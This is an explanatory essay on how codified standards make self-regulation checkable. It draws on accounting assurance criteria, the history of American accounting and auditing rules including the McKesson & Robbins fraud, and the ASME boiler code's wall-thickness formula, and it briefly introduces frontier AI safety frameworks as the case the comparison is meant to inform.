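# Codified Standards and the Verification of Self-Regulation: Accounting, Engineering, Nuclear Power and Frontier AI

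## What an auditor needs before a promise can be checked

A codified standard is a requirement that a recognised body has written down in advance, in terms definite enough for different people to apply it to the same case and reach much the same answer. Examples include accounting rules, the codes that engineers follow in building steam boilers, and the operating limits in a nuclear plant's licence. Such standards matter to self-regulation, in which a company or an industry writes the rules for its own conduct and takes the main responsibility for keeping them. Self-regulation often appears where a technology moves faster than legislators do, or where the companies know far more about the hazard than anyone else. The company both writes its own safety rules and reports that it follows them, so a regulator, customer or neighbour who wants more than its word needs somebody independent to check,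 and that person needs something to compare the company's conduct with.

Developers of the most capable AI models regulate themselves partly through safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from their models, such as the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has committed to further safeguards or a decision, and describes the evaluations, or tests, used to determine whether a model has reached them. It also lists safeguards, such as security against model theft or filters that block dangerous requests, and explains how the company decides whether to continue training a model, release it or hold it back. In the purely voluntary case, the developer writes the framework and judges its own compliance.

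### Three questions about one promise

An outsider could ask three questions about a factory owner who has promised to maintain the pump that feeds the fire sprinklers. The conformity question is whether a company did what it promised or what a rule required, which here means whether the owner did the promised maintenance. The adequacy question is whether that maintenance, even if the owner does all of it, is enough to keep the pump ready for a fire. The third question is whether harm will occur, in this case whether the factory will burn down.

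The answers can differ. The owner may complete every item on a maintenance list that leaves out the part most likely to fail. Good maintenance makes disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out. A factory with a seized pump may also go thirty years without a fire, so the absence of fires is weak evidence that the pump works.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants have a worked-out method, called an assurance engagement, for answering questions of this kind on behalf of outsiders. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for these engagements. Its general standard for subjects other than historical financial statements is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013).

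An engagement has three parties. The responsible party, the factory owner in the example, answers for what is being examined. The practitioner is the independent examiner. The intended users are the people who will rely on the result, perhaps an insurer or the fire authority. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner. The users matter from the start because a practitioner cannot judge whether a benchmark is suitable without knowing what decision it has to serve. *Structuring Assurance Engagements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), therefore advises practitioners to accept work for unidentified readers only if they can at least picture a typical one.

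The remaining parts are easiest to see on the pump:

- The underlying subject matter is the upkeep of the pump.
- The criteria are the benchmarks against which somebody measures or evaluates that upkeep. For financial statements, accounting standards do this job.
- The subject matter information is the result of the comparison, for example the owner's statement that the pump passed every test last year.
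- The evidence is whatever the practitioner uses to reach a conclusion: test logs, calibration certificates for the flow meter, a test that the practitioner watches in person.
- The report sets out the practitioner's conclusion in writing.

Usually the owner does the measuring and the practitioner checks the result, an arrangement the IAASB calls an attestation engagement. It needs criteria, as does a direct engagement, in which the practitioner does the measuring.

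This method suits the conformity question best, because the answer lies in past conduct, which leaves records. It can also partly address adequacy. ICAEW separates assurance that a company has described its controls fairly, that their design is suitable, and that they worked in operation. Suitability of design is a limited form of the adequacy question. In one of the guide's case studies, a company agreed control objectives with its customers, and the practitioner's opinion was to cover whether the design of the controls suited those objectives. The company and its customers had already settled what would count as enough, so the practitioner could compare the design with that standard. Where nobody has settled what counts as enough, the practitioner can only offer a personal view on engineering or safety. Forecasts of harm are even harder to check. Practitioners may report on prospective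 information, but the IAASB warns them to expect less objective evidence for it than for historical information.

### When criteria are suitable

The IAASB requires benchmarks, or criteria, to have five characteristics before a practitioner accepts the work. *AT Section 101*, the attestation standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires four. The examples in the last column are illustrative.

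| International test (IAASB) | American test (PCAOB) | An example of what it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance: the resulting information helps users to decide | Relevance to the subject matter | A count of safety meetings, when users want to know whether the equipment works |
| Completeness: the information omits no factor likely to affect users' decisions | Completeness: no omission that would alter the conclusion | A checklist without the part most likely to fail |
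| Reliability: different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Measurability: reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words | "Good condition", with no indication of how to tell |
| Neutrality: freedom from bias | Objectivity: freedom from bias | A pass mark that the company chose because it already meets it |
| Understandability: the intended users can understand the resulting information | No separate test; if outsiders would misread the criteria, the practitioner restricts the report to parties who understand them | A technical score that an insurer cannot interpret |

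The two lists differ less than they seem to, and they have grown closer. The PCAOB took its text from the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which has since replaced its own version. The new version is based on the international standard and took effect for reports dated from May 2017, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016). A further American revision is under way. If the institute's standards board adopts it, the earliest general effective date would be June 2029, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026).

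Vague promises fail the test of reliability, which the American list calls measurability. The IAASB rules out "vague descriptions of expectations" as criteria. The PCAOB says that competent people who apply the same criterion should ordinarily obtain materially similar measurements. Neither body requires numbers or unanimity, and the PCAOB accepts that practitioners will sometimes reach different conclusions, because many evaluations require considerable judgment. For laws and regulations, ICAEW's online guidance on criteria suggests asking whether two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under the rule. If they could, the rule is probably too vague to serve as a criterion.

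More than one set of criteria can pass the tests. Customer satisfaction is the standard example. One company may measure it by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, another by repeat purchases within three months. Both measures can be suitable, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. Under the PCAOB's text, the responsible party or the client chooses the criteria, so a self-regulating company can have considerable influence over the result before any practitioner arrives.

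### One pump, two promises

Either of these sentences might stand in the factory owner's safety manual. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The pump shall be adequately maintained.
2. The pump shall deliver at least 2,000 litres a minute in a test every 92 days.

The first sentence is relevant, since the insurer wants to know about maintenance, but it isn't reliable. One engineer may take "adequately" to mean the manufacturer's full service schedule, while another may take it to mean only that the pump started when last tried. An owner who replaces the seals every year and an owner who waits for them to leak could both report adequate maintenance, so the sentence would fail ICAEW's check. It is also incomplete, because the wording doesn't require the owner to mention the leak, and it isn't neutral, because the person with the most to gain decides what "adequately" covers. Even its understandability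 is doubtful, since the insurer and the owner may take it to mean different things.

With the second sentence, two practitioners who read the same log would nearly always agree, because they need only check whether it records a test, whether the test fell within 92 days of the last one, and whether the meter showed at least 2,000 litres. The flow from a pump depends on the pressure it works against, so the criterion should also specify that pressure. A few more lines would be enough to do this and to settle whether a test on day 93 is a breach or falls within a grace period.

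Completeness is harder to satisfy. A flow test shows how the pump performed that day on mains power, but not whether it would start on emergency power or keep running for four hours, and an insurer might care about both. Neutrality depends on how the figure of 2,000 was chosen. If the owner picked it because a worn pump can still manage it, the criterion is biased, even if it is easy to measure.

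Now suppose the sprinklers need 3,000 litres a minute. The practitioner can truthfully report that the pump met its criterion in every test, even though the sprinklers would run short of water in a fire. The number makes it easy for the practitioner to check conformity, but whoever chose it remains responsible for its adequacy.

### Who wrote the criteria

How closely a practitioner must examine the criteria depends largely on their source. The IAASB lets practitioners presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law or regulation, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent due process, provided that they are relevant to the users and nothing suggests otherwise. The PCAOB likewise treats criteria as ordinarily suitable if they come from expert groups whose due process includes publishing a draft for comment. This presumption is sensible because public comment lets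 the people who will rely on the criteria object to an omission or a lenient measure before anyone uses the criteria, so they have already been partly tested for completeness and neutrality.

It remains a presumption, and practitioners differ on how far it extends. The Journal of Accountancy's *A New Look at the Attestation Standards* (2001) cites the COSO framework, an American benchmark for internal control, as an example of criteria the standards acknowledge as suitable. ICAEW regards neither COSO nor ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, as suitable on its own, and says ISO/IEC 27001 first needs converting into control objectives specific to the organisation. *Suitable criteria*, published on the Canadian standard-setters' website, FRAS Canada, warns more generally that a framework's high-level principles may lack the detail to serve as criteria.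 In one case in ICAEW's guide, an asset manager wanted assurance on how it applied the UK Stewardship Code, which has seven principles for how investors should oversee the companies they own. The practitioner and the manager considered only four of them suitable for objective evaluation, including those on conflicts of interest and voting, so they limited the report to those four.

Criteria written by the company itself are not presumed suitable, because the company may have left out any it would fail. The PCAOB therefore has practitioners evaluate such criteria against each of the four attributes. For criteria that a company designs for one engagement, the IAASB thinks it desirable that the intended users or the party paying for the work acknowledge them as suitable, and it excludes any that would produce a misleading report. A company may still write its own criteria, and ICAEW mentions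 an internal code of conduct and an agreed number of committee meetings a year as benchmarks that can work. Where a law is too loose, ICAEW's remedy is for management to write down how it has applied the law and why. The practitioner then reports against both the law and that document.

If the criteria fail and the company will not change them, the practitioner should decline the work. The IAASB makes one exception, for engagements required by law, and even then the practitioner may not claim in the report to have followed the international standards. A practitioner who discovers the defect after starting must consider withdrawing or, if they continue, must qualify the conclusion, give an adverse one or give none. These rules protect readers from relying too heavily on the report. A favourable report on "adequate maintenance" would tell the insurer only that one accountant thought the maintenance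 adequate by their own measure, but the insurer would probably take it as a stronger assurance.

### How much assurance, and the option of giving none

Practitioners offer assurance at two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, which American standards call an examination, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion that the pump met the criteria. A limited assurance engagement, which American standards call a review, leaves a higher risk. The practitioner states the conclusion in negative form, roughly that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the owner's statement was materially wrong. Under the PCAOB's text, a review generally consists of inquiries and analysis, such as interviewing the maintenance manager and looking for odd patterns in the figures. For an examination, the practitioner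 can add inspection, outside confirmation and direct observation, and might check the meter's calibration and watch the pump during a test.

A practitioner cannot make up for vague criteria by offering a review, which gives less assurance than an examination. The PCAOB and ICAEW both say explicitly that criteria unsuitable for an examination are also unsuitable for a review. No amount of evidence can settle what a word like "adequately" means.

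The other possibility is to give no overall conclusion. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner and the client agree on specific tests, and the practitioner performs them and reports the findings. Such a report might state that the practitioner inspected 20 test records and found that 19 tests fell within 92 days of the previous one and one came after 97 days. The reader decides whether the late test matters. This work is not assurance under the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), though it is attestation under American standards. It suits a company whose rules are only partly checkable, because the practitioner can test the definite parts without vouching for the whole. Even so, under the same standard a practitioner may accept the work only if the procedures and findings can be described in objective terms that leave no room for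 varying interpretations, so "check that the pump is adequately maintained" would not qualify as a procedure either.

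## How American accounting and auditing standards were written

An auditor's report on an American company's accounts relies on two sets of standards. Generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) determine how the company should prepare its accounts, for example when a sale counts as revenue or how to value unsold goods on the balance sheet. Generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) determine how much work an auditor must do, and how competently, before giving an opinion on those accounts. Meeting one set of standards doesn't guarantee that the other is met. A company may publish accurate accounts that its auditor barely checked, and an auditor may take every step that GAAS requires and still miss a good forgery.

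### Audits without a rulebook

British accounting firms were sending people to audit American companies by the 1890s, but these auditors had little guidance to consult. The SEC Historical Society, which keeps an archive on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, quotes an accountant who complained in 1909 that lawyers had a Supreme Court to follow, whereas each member of his own profession had "to be a law unto himself". The Federal Reserve published a bulletin called *Uniform Accounting* in 1917, but it left most accounting choices to professional judgment. Its main drafter was a committee of the American Institute of Accountants, the forerunner of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. After the crash of 1929, the Institute and the New York Stock Exchange agreed on five broad principles, and from 1932 the exchange required its listed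 companies to have an audit.

Congress then passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies that offered securities to the public to file accounts certified by an independent accountant. *I Ask the Profession to Stand Still* (Doron, 2011) recounts that a senator at the hearings on the act asked Colonel Arthur Carter, of the New York accountants' society, who audited the auditors, and Carter replied, "Our conscience." The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and gave it power over the reports of listed companies.

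By this time auditors were certifying that accounts followed accepted principles, but nobody had compiled a full list of them. The phrase "generally accepted accounting principles" first appeared in the American Institute of Accountants' *Examination of Financial Statements by Independent Public Accountants* (1936), according to Moussalli's timeline of American accounting, compiled for the centenary of the Journal of Accountancy. *To What Extent Can the Practice of Accounting Be Reduced to Rules* (Couchman, Simpson and colleagues, 1937) records a round table in New York on the problem. Harold Simpson, of Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, observed there that accountants had "no convenient reference medium" for the principles they cited in their certificates. Beyond the five agreed with the stock exchange, they had to search through articles and textbooks, and much of that material was controversial.

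In a 1937 speech that Doron quotes, Carman Blough, the SEC's first chief accountant, said that hundreds of filings had almost persuaded him that, beyond double-entry bookkeeping, there were "very few principles of accounting" on which the country's accountants agreed. One of his rulings, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), illustrates how basic the open questions were. A manufacturer had bought back some of its own shares, waited for the market to improve, and resold 12,200 of them for $488,211.83 more than it had paid. Blough ruled in May 1938 that this gain was capital, not profit, because the company could have achieved the same result by cancelling the old shares and issuing new ones, and money that shareholders pay a company for newly issued shares is not profit.

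Many practitioners defended this looseness. Charles Couchman, who chaired the round table, argued that business kept producing new kinds of legitimate transactions, so a rigid rule would eventually force an accountant to misstate the facts. Simpson added that several methods could be acceptable within one broad principle, and that the choice among them usually belonged to management. A Canadian participant reported a colleague's view that reducing accounting to rules "just can't be done". In his farewell address that year, the Institute's president asked the profession to stand still, and Doron takes his title from that line.

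Couchman's objection was serious, because no rule's drafters can foresee every case. But it didn't help an investor holding a signed certificate, who could not tell whether an unusual accounting treatment was the most truthful one available or merely the most flattering.

### Substantial authoritative support

The SEC had the legal power to write accounting rules itself. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*, Blough argued that the agency had neither the time nor the resources to do so, but he also warned accountants that it would act if they did not narrow their differences. Meanwhile, companies had learned to defend doubtful accounting by explaining it in a footnote.

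In April 1938 a divided SEC adopted a two-sentence policy. The SEC would presume accounts to be misleading, whatever the footnotes disclosed, if they followed principles that lacked "substantial authoritative support" and the matter was material, meaning large or important enough to affect a reader's decisions. If the SEC and a company disagreed about the right principle, disclosure would be enough only if the company's method had such support and the SEC had not already published its own position.

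The policy contained no accounting principles, but it attached a penalty to having no authority to cite, which gave the profession a strong reason to produce one. Under the current federal rule, *Form, order, and terminology*, the SEC still presumes that accounts departing from GAAP are misleading unless it has provided otherwise.

The Institute's Committee on Accounting Procedure took on the work. Moussalli dates its effective start as a standard-setter to 1938, its first bulletin to 1939, and its first codification of the accumulated rules to 1953. By 1959 it had issued 51 bulletins. These partly resolved Simpson's complaint, since accountants could now look up answers to many recurring questions. But the committee could not compel anyone to follow them, and by its own account its opinions generally carried weight only so far as accountants accepted them.

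### The investment credit

The Accounting Principles Board replaced the committee in 1959, and within three years it had learned how little power it had. In 1962 Congress gave companies a tax credit for buying new equipment, which raised the question of when to count the benefit as profit. Suppose a company received a $70,000 credit for buying a machine that would last ten years. It could add the full amount to that year's profit, on the view that the credit was a tax cut, or add $7,000 a year for ten years, on the view that the credit made the machine cheaper and that a company earns nothing by buying things. There were respectable arguments for both methods, but the first made the current year's profit look much better.

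The Board chose to spread the benefit. Moussalli records that corporate managers, the Treasury and many members of Congress opposed the decision. The SEC declared that companies need not follow it, and some of the largest audit firms declined to make their clients do so. In 1964 the Board gave way and accepted both methods, so two identical companies could buy identical machines and report different profits, each with a clean audit report.

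The standard was clear enough that two accountants applying it to the same machine would have reached the same figure. It failed because the people who had to apply it didn't accept it, and the only body able to compel them had refused to do so. A later quarrel over mergers and goodwill did the Board still more damage. After the Board issued its opinions on them in 1970, three of the eight biggest firms told the Institute that they had lost confidence in the Board.

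In 1973 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over standard-setting. It was separate from the Institute, and its full-time members had to leave their firms and employers. It also had support that its predecessor had lacked. A professional conduct rule that took effect that year barred accountants from certifying conformity with GAAP where the accounts departed materially from a recognised standard, unless following the standard would have made them misleading. That exception preserved part of Couchman's objection. In December the SEC announced that it would treat the FASB's standards as having substantial authoritative support, and practices contrary to them as lacking it.

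Over the next decades GAAP accumulated in bulletins, opinions, statements and interpretations of different rank, and accountants had to know which outranked which. In 2009, 72 years after Simpson asked for a reference medium, the FASB replaced them with a single *Accounting Standards Codification*, arranged by topic. Nothing outside the Codification has authority except the SEC's rules for the companies that file with it.

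### What McKesson & Robbins faked

Auditing seemed to be in better order than accounting in the 1930s. The country had only about 15,000 certified public accountants in 1933, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Accounting Profession*, but their procedures were relatively developed. The Institute's 1936 bulletin set out a programme of audit work, but only as a guide for each auditor to adapt to the engagement.

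In December 1938 a fraud came to light at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Its president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud, and three of his brothers worked with him under false names. The company had reported assets of more than $87 million for 1937. The SEC later established that about $19 million of that did not exist: $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (money that customers owed) and $75,000 in the bank.

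The invented business was a foreign trade in crude drugs. McKesson pretended to buy the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which supposedly kept them in their own warehouses, and to sell them abroad through an agent, W.W. Smith & Company. A Montreal bank, Manning & Company, supposedly paid the suppliers and collected from the customers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all fictions or fronts. *Auditing Cases That Made A Difference* (Foster and Strauch, 2009) describes how one brother produced the correspondence in Brooklyn, with a separate typewriter for each imaginary firm. The foreign customers were real companies, but they had done no such business with McKesson.

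Price, Waterhouse & Co., the best-known audit firm in the country, had audited Musica's enterprises for fourteen years. Its staff examined the invoices and contracts, which were in order because Musica's people had fabricated them. They relied on confirmation of the bank balance, but the bank was also Musica's. They did not ask customers to confirm their debts, inspect the stock, or question the employees who had supposedly counted it. They also made no independent inquiries about the agent and the bank, on whose word the whole trade depended. The auditors spent about 97 per cent of their time on the other parts of the company, mostly wholesale houses, where the business was genuine.

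Musica had used a similar trick in 1913, when his family traded in human hair. He borrowed against invoices for $370,000 of it. Foster and Strauch relate that a suspicious bank had the crates examined and found barbershop sweepings worth about $250.

### Whether the auditors had broken any rule

In its inquiry, the SEC examined what Price, Waterhouse had done, how closely that followed generally accepted auditing practice, and whether the accepted practice was adequate to make accounts reliable. It treated conformity to accepted practice and the adequacy of that practice as separate questions.

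Conformity was hard to judge without a binding code. The Commission called twelve accountants from other firms as expert witnesses and studied the leading textbooks to find out what auditors normally did. The answer was clear on some points, such as confirming receivables with customers, which was good practice but optional. The experts split on inventories. A large part of the profession held that an auditor need only check the records, while an equally authoritative group held that the auditor should see the goods.

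The SEC concluded that the scope and procedures of the audits had substantially conformed to what the profession then considered mandatory. It still blamed the firm for working without the vigilance and curiosity that every textbook recommended. It also found accepted practice inadequate, because regular inspection of stock and confirmation of receivables should have exposed the fraud.

Price, Waterhouse replied that no practical audit could defeat a conspiracy led by a company's own president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of trying. The Commission answered that cost was irrelevant in this case. Checking every transaction would only have taken the same staff through more forged documents, when they needed evidence from other sources.

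In May 1939, within six months of the exposure and before the inquiry had reported, the Institute's council adopted new auditing procedures. The membership approved a revised version that September. The text appears at the start of the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Where inventories were material, auditors had to attend the stock count "wherever practicable and reasonable" and satisfy themselves that the company's methods worked. Where receivables were a significant share of current or total assets, auditors had to confirm them by writing directly to the debtors, again where practicable and reasonable. Auditors used their judgment to decide how many letters to send and when.

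### One stock count, before and after 1939

A single audit check can illustrate the change. A hypothetical drug wholesaler reports 10,000 cases of camphor in its own warehouse, valued at $50 a case.

| Step | Before 1939 | After 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The company owns camphor worth $500,000 | The same |
| Criterion for the accounts | The camphor exists, and its value follows accepted accounting principles | The same |
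| Criterion for the audit | Tests of the inventory records can be enough; seeing the goods is optional | The auditor attends the count wherever practicable and reasonable |
| Procedure | Compare the count sheets with the ledger, trace prices to invoices, redo the arithmetic, ask managers to confirm the total | Do all of this, and also watch the count, question the people counting, and have some cases recounted |
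| Evidence | Documents that the company wrote or holds | The same documents, and the auditor's own notes of what was on the shelves |
| Exception | An auditor who stayed away from the count has nothing to report | An auditor who could not attend may have to qualify the opinion; from 1941, a report filed with the SEC must name the omitted step and give the reason |

Suppose that 2,000 of the cases are missing and someone has altered the count sheets to hide it. An auditor working before 1939 could compare the sheets with the ledger, find that they agreed, and sign. An auditor in the warehouse after 1939 has a good chance of noticing that a fifth of the stock is missing. The chance is smaller if the cases are present but hold the wrong powder, because attending the count does not give an auditor the expertise to identify chemicals. The Institute said that an accountant is not "a general appraiser,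 valuer, or expert in materials".

The figures for the accounts and the principle behind them are the same in both columns. Only the auditor's duty changed, and it became much easier to judge whether auditors had met it, because a reviewer can see from the audit file whether somebody attended the count and what they wrote down.

The new rules would have worked unevenly against the fraud at McKesson. From the middle of 1935, the fictitious drugs were supposedly held in Canada by the suppliers. The 1939 text accepted written confirmation for goods held by outside custodians, and Musica's typists could have forged it. The text also required supplementary inquiries where the sums were significant, so detection would have depended on how thorough those inquiries were. The receivables rule would probably have worked better, because the supposed debtors were real foreign firms with no reason to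 lie. A letter to any of them should have brought a reply questioning the debt.

### From procedures to standards

Auditors and the SEC disagreed about whether audit reports should disclose omitted checks. The Institute's first version, in May 1939, recommended that auditors disclose any failure to carry out the new checks. By September it had dropped this recommendation for cases where the auditor was otherwise satisfied, arguing that such disclosures cast unwarranted doubt on sound accounts. The SEC overruled it with an amended rule, effective March 1941, that required auditors to name every normal procedure they had omitted for a significant item and explain why.

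The same rule required auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", which the SEC distinguished from procedures. Procedures were the steps that skilled accountants ordinarily took or that professional bodies prescribed, such as writing to debtors. Standards included both those steps and the competence with which trained people applied them. Price, Waterhouse had largely performed the accepted procedures, but without curiosity, so the firm would have satisfied a rule about procedures alone.

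The Commission considered prescribing the audit steps itself but decided not to, so long as the profession kept improving its own. Auditors were therefore certifying that they had met standards nobody had yet written down as such, much as they had earlier certified conformity with unlisted accounting principles. In the late 1940s the Institute wrote ten short standards. Three required the auditor to be properly trained, independent in attitude, and careful. Three required the auditor to plan and supervise the work, study the company's internal controls, and gather enough sound evidence to support an opinion. The other four covered the report, in which the auditor had to state whether the accounts followed GAAP and whether the company had applied it consistently, point out inadequate disclosures, and either give an opinion on the accounts as a whole or explain why not.

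Taken alone, most of the ten standards would fail the reliability test for criteria. "Due professional care", for example, is not much more definite than "adequately maintained". The standards were workable because auditors also had more detailed statements to follow, including the 1939 rules on inventory and receivables, and because a court or regulator could ask other auditors what care would have meant in a given case.

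The profession kept control of auditing standards for another half-century. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the PCAOB the job of setting standards for audits of public companies, and the PCAOB began by adopting the profession's existing standards as interim ones. The Institute still writes the standards for audits of private companies. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted a single standard, AS 1000, to replace four interim standards that contained the auditor's general duties. It keeps the requirements for independence, competence, scepticism and due professional care, which are still stated in general terms some 75 years after the Institute first set them down. The revision also spelled out the lead partner's responsibility for supervising and reviewing the work, and it cut the time for completing the audit file from 45 days to 14, a deadline that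 an inspector can easily check.

### Judgments that the codes leave open

Both codes rely on the concept of materiality, because neither accountants nor auditors could work if every small error mattered. The legal test, as described in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*, is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would attach importance to the matter in deciding whether to buy the security. Auditors need a number to plan their work, and many came to use 5 per cent of profit as a rule of thumb.

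In a 1999 bulletin, summarised in FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Alert*, the SEC's staff accepted a percentage as a first step in assessing an error but rejected it as the whole test, and they gave errors below 5 per cent no safe harbour. Suppose that a company earns $100 million and overstates its earnings by $4 million, which is below the 5 per cent line. If analysts expected $102 million, the error has turned a missed forecast into a beaten one, and under the staff's guidance, the auditor should consider that. The same applies to an error that turns a loss into a profit, keeps a borrower within its loan terms, raises the managers' bonuses or hides an unlawful payment. A fixed percentage would have been easier to audit against, but managers would have known exactly how much they could misstate, and the SEC was then trying to stop companies from managing their earnings in this way.

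Accounting estimates also require judgment. A company whose customers owe it $10 million has to deduct the amount it expects never to collect. GAAP requires this estimate and governs how the company makes it, but no rule can determine the correct figure, which depends on next year's bankruptcies. The auditor can test the data, compare earlier estimates with what happened, and assess whether the assumptions are reasonable. Two competent auditors might agree that the method was sound but agree on the figure only within a range, with one accepting $200,000 and the other $350,000.

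The going-concern judgment comes closest to pure forecasting. Accounts normally assume that a company will stay in business. The assumption matters because a half-built machine is worth far less in a liquidation than on a working production line. The auditor must consider whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep going for about the next year. The codes set the period and list warning signs, such as repeated losses or a loan in default, but the auditor still has to judge whether the bank will renew the loan.

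### Who enforces them

For public companies, the SEC enforces both the accounting and the auditing standards. It can refuse accounts that depart from GAAP and require the company to correct them, and it can bring proceedings to bar an accountant from practising before it. Its first 112 accounting releases, which run to 1968, include more than a dozen such proceedings, some against large national firms. Since Sarbanes-Oxley, the PCAOB has registered the firms that audit public companies, inspected samples of their work for conformity with the auditing standards, and fined or suspended firms that fall short.

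State boards license individual accountants and can revoke their licences. Investors can sue auditors, and the SEC has tried to keep such lawsuits an effective deterrent. According to the SEC, its chief accountant ruled in 1941 that an auditor was no longer independent because the client had promised to cover any losses from the auditor's own negligence. He reasoned that the promise removed or greatly weakened one of the main incentives to be objective.

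Private companies face much less oversight than public ones. No federal agency routinely reviews their accounts, and many have to follow GAAP only if a lender, an investor or a contract requires it. Their auditors answer to the state boards, the courts and the Institute, which since 1988 has required its members in public practice to undergo review by other accountants.

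## How boiler codes replaced judgment with calculation

Accounting codes leave some of the hardest questions, such as how much of a company's receivables will never be paid, to the auditor's judgment. The engineers who wrote the American boiler code could leave less to judgment, because whether a boiler is strong enough can largely be calculated.

### Explosions, insurers and the first rules

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. If the shell tears, the hot water inside flashes into steam and can bring down the building. Thousands of boilers exploded in the United States and Europe in the nineteenth century, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. Sawmills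 and other woodworking plants had the most, with 47.

Those figures came from an insurer, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded. Hartford had to pay when a boiler it insured failed, so it wanted inspections, and Design World, an engineering magazine, credits Hartford's inspectors with setting high standards for construction. But owners who bought no policy could ignore those standards. Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained in 1869 that the country had a system for inspecting boilers on ships but almost no supervision of the far more numerous boilers on land.

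In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed, and burning coals started fires fed by broken gas lines. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* puts the toll at 58 dead and 117 injured. After an explosion at another shoe factory, in Lynn in 1906, the governor demanded action in his inaugural address, according to ASME. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules in 1907, and a five-man Board of Boiler Rules worked out the requirements. According to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, these limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch (psi) and included guidelines for plugs and rivets. In 1910 an explosion in an Ohio city rattled the windows of a watch factory on the far side of town, and Farm Collector reports that about 10,000 people came to see the wreck that day. Ohio passed its own boiler law in 1911.

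Manufacturers that sold boilers across the country now faced the prospect of different rules in every state. Edward Meier, the president of ASME, also ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. In 1911 he proposed that the society write a single code. John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired the committee, and ASME describes its volunteers as coming from manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups. The first edition, dated 1914 and published in 1915, had 114 small pages. The code now fills 28 books, by ASME's count.

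Like the accountants' first rule-writing committee, ASME could not compel anyone to follow its rules. States and cities made the rules binding by adopting them into law, and in 1919 their chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce the code uniformly. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the part of the code's 1943 edition that covers vessels such as compressed-air tanks, lists representatives from 24 states, the District of Columbia, Hawaii and 17 cities that had accepted at least one section of the code. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition of the ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) reports that all 50 states have now adopted some or all of it.

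### How thick the wall must be

"The shell shall be strong enough" would be no easier to check than "the pump shall be adequately maintained". For a cylindrical pressure vessel, the code instead gives a formula for the minimum thickness of the wall:

**t = PR / (SE − 0.6P)**

- t is the minimum wall thickness, in inches.
- P is the maximum allowable working pressure, in psi above the pressure of the atmosphere.
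- R is the inside radius of the cylinder, in inches.
- S is the maximum allowable stress, which is the greatest pull, in pounds per square inch of metal, that the code permits for that steel at that temperature.
- E is the joint efficiency, which is the strength of the lengthwise seam as a fraction of the strength of solid plate. A shell without a seam has an E of 1.

The formula comes from a balance of forces. On every inch of the cylinder's length, the pressure pushes its two lengthwise halves apart with a force of 2PR. Two strips of wall, each t inches thick, hold the halves together with a permitted force of 2tSE. Setting the two forces equal gives t = PR/SE. The 0.6P term thickens the wall slightly because the stress at the inner surface is somewhat higher than the average. The formula holds as long as the wall is no thicker than half the inside radius, and the code has another for thicker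 walls.

Suppose a tank has a working pressure of 200 psi, an inside radius of 24 inches, steel with an allowable stress of 20,000 psi, and a seam with an efficiency of 0.85. Then:

t = (200 × 24) / (20,000 × 0.85 − 0.6 × 200) = 4,800 / 16,880 ≈ 0.284 inches

Anyone with a thickness gauge can now check the wall against that figure. The tank also needs extra metal if its contents will corrode it, and the code leaves the amount to the user and the designer. If they expect corrosion to remove an eighth of an inch over the tank's life, the wall needs to be about 0.41 inches thick.

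Livingston and Scavuzzo (1998), in *Pressure Vessels*, call this method "design by rule" and note that it keeps analysis to a minimum. It still leaves a little freedom, because the 2021 edition has four formulas for such cylinders, and CIS's *Internal pressure design calculation of cylinders* reports that their results differ slightly.

### The margin inside S

Most of the judgment now goes into setting S, the allowable stress. Steel with an allowable stress of 20,000 psi may have a tensile strength, the stress at which it pulls apart, of 70,000 psi, which the committee has divided by 3.5. The margin allows for what the simple formula leaves out, such as flaws in the plate and high local stresses around openings. A separate limit keeps S to about two-thirds of the yield strength, the stress at which the steel begins to stretch permanently, and the lower of the two limits normally applies.

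The committee reduced the divisor from five in the 1943 edition to four by the 1990s, then to 3.5 in 1999 (The Hendrix Group Reporter, *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code*, 2000). The table applies each divisor to the same tank and the same 70,000 psi steel.

| Divisor of tensile strength | Allowable stress S | Minimum wall thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14,000 psi | 0.407 in |
| 4 | 17,500 psi | 0.325 in |
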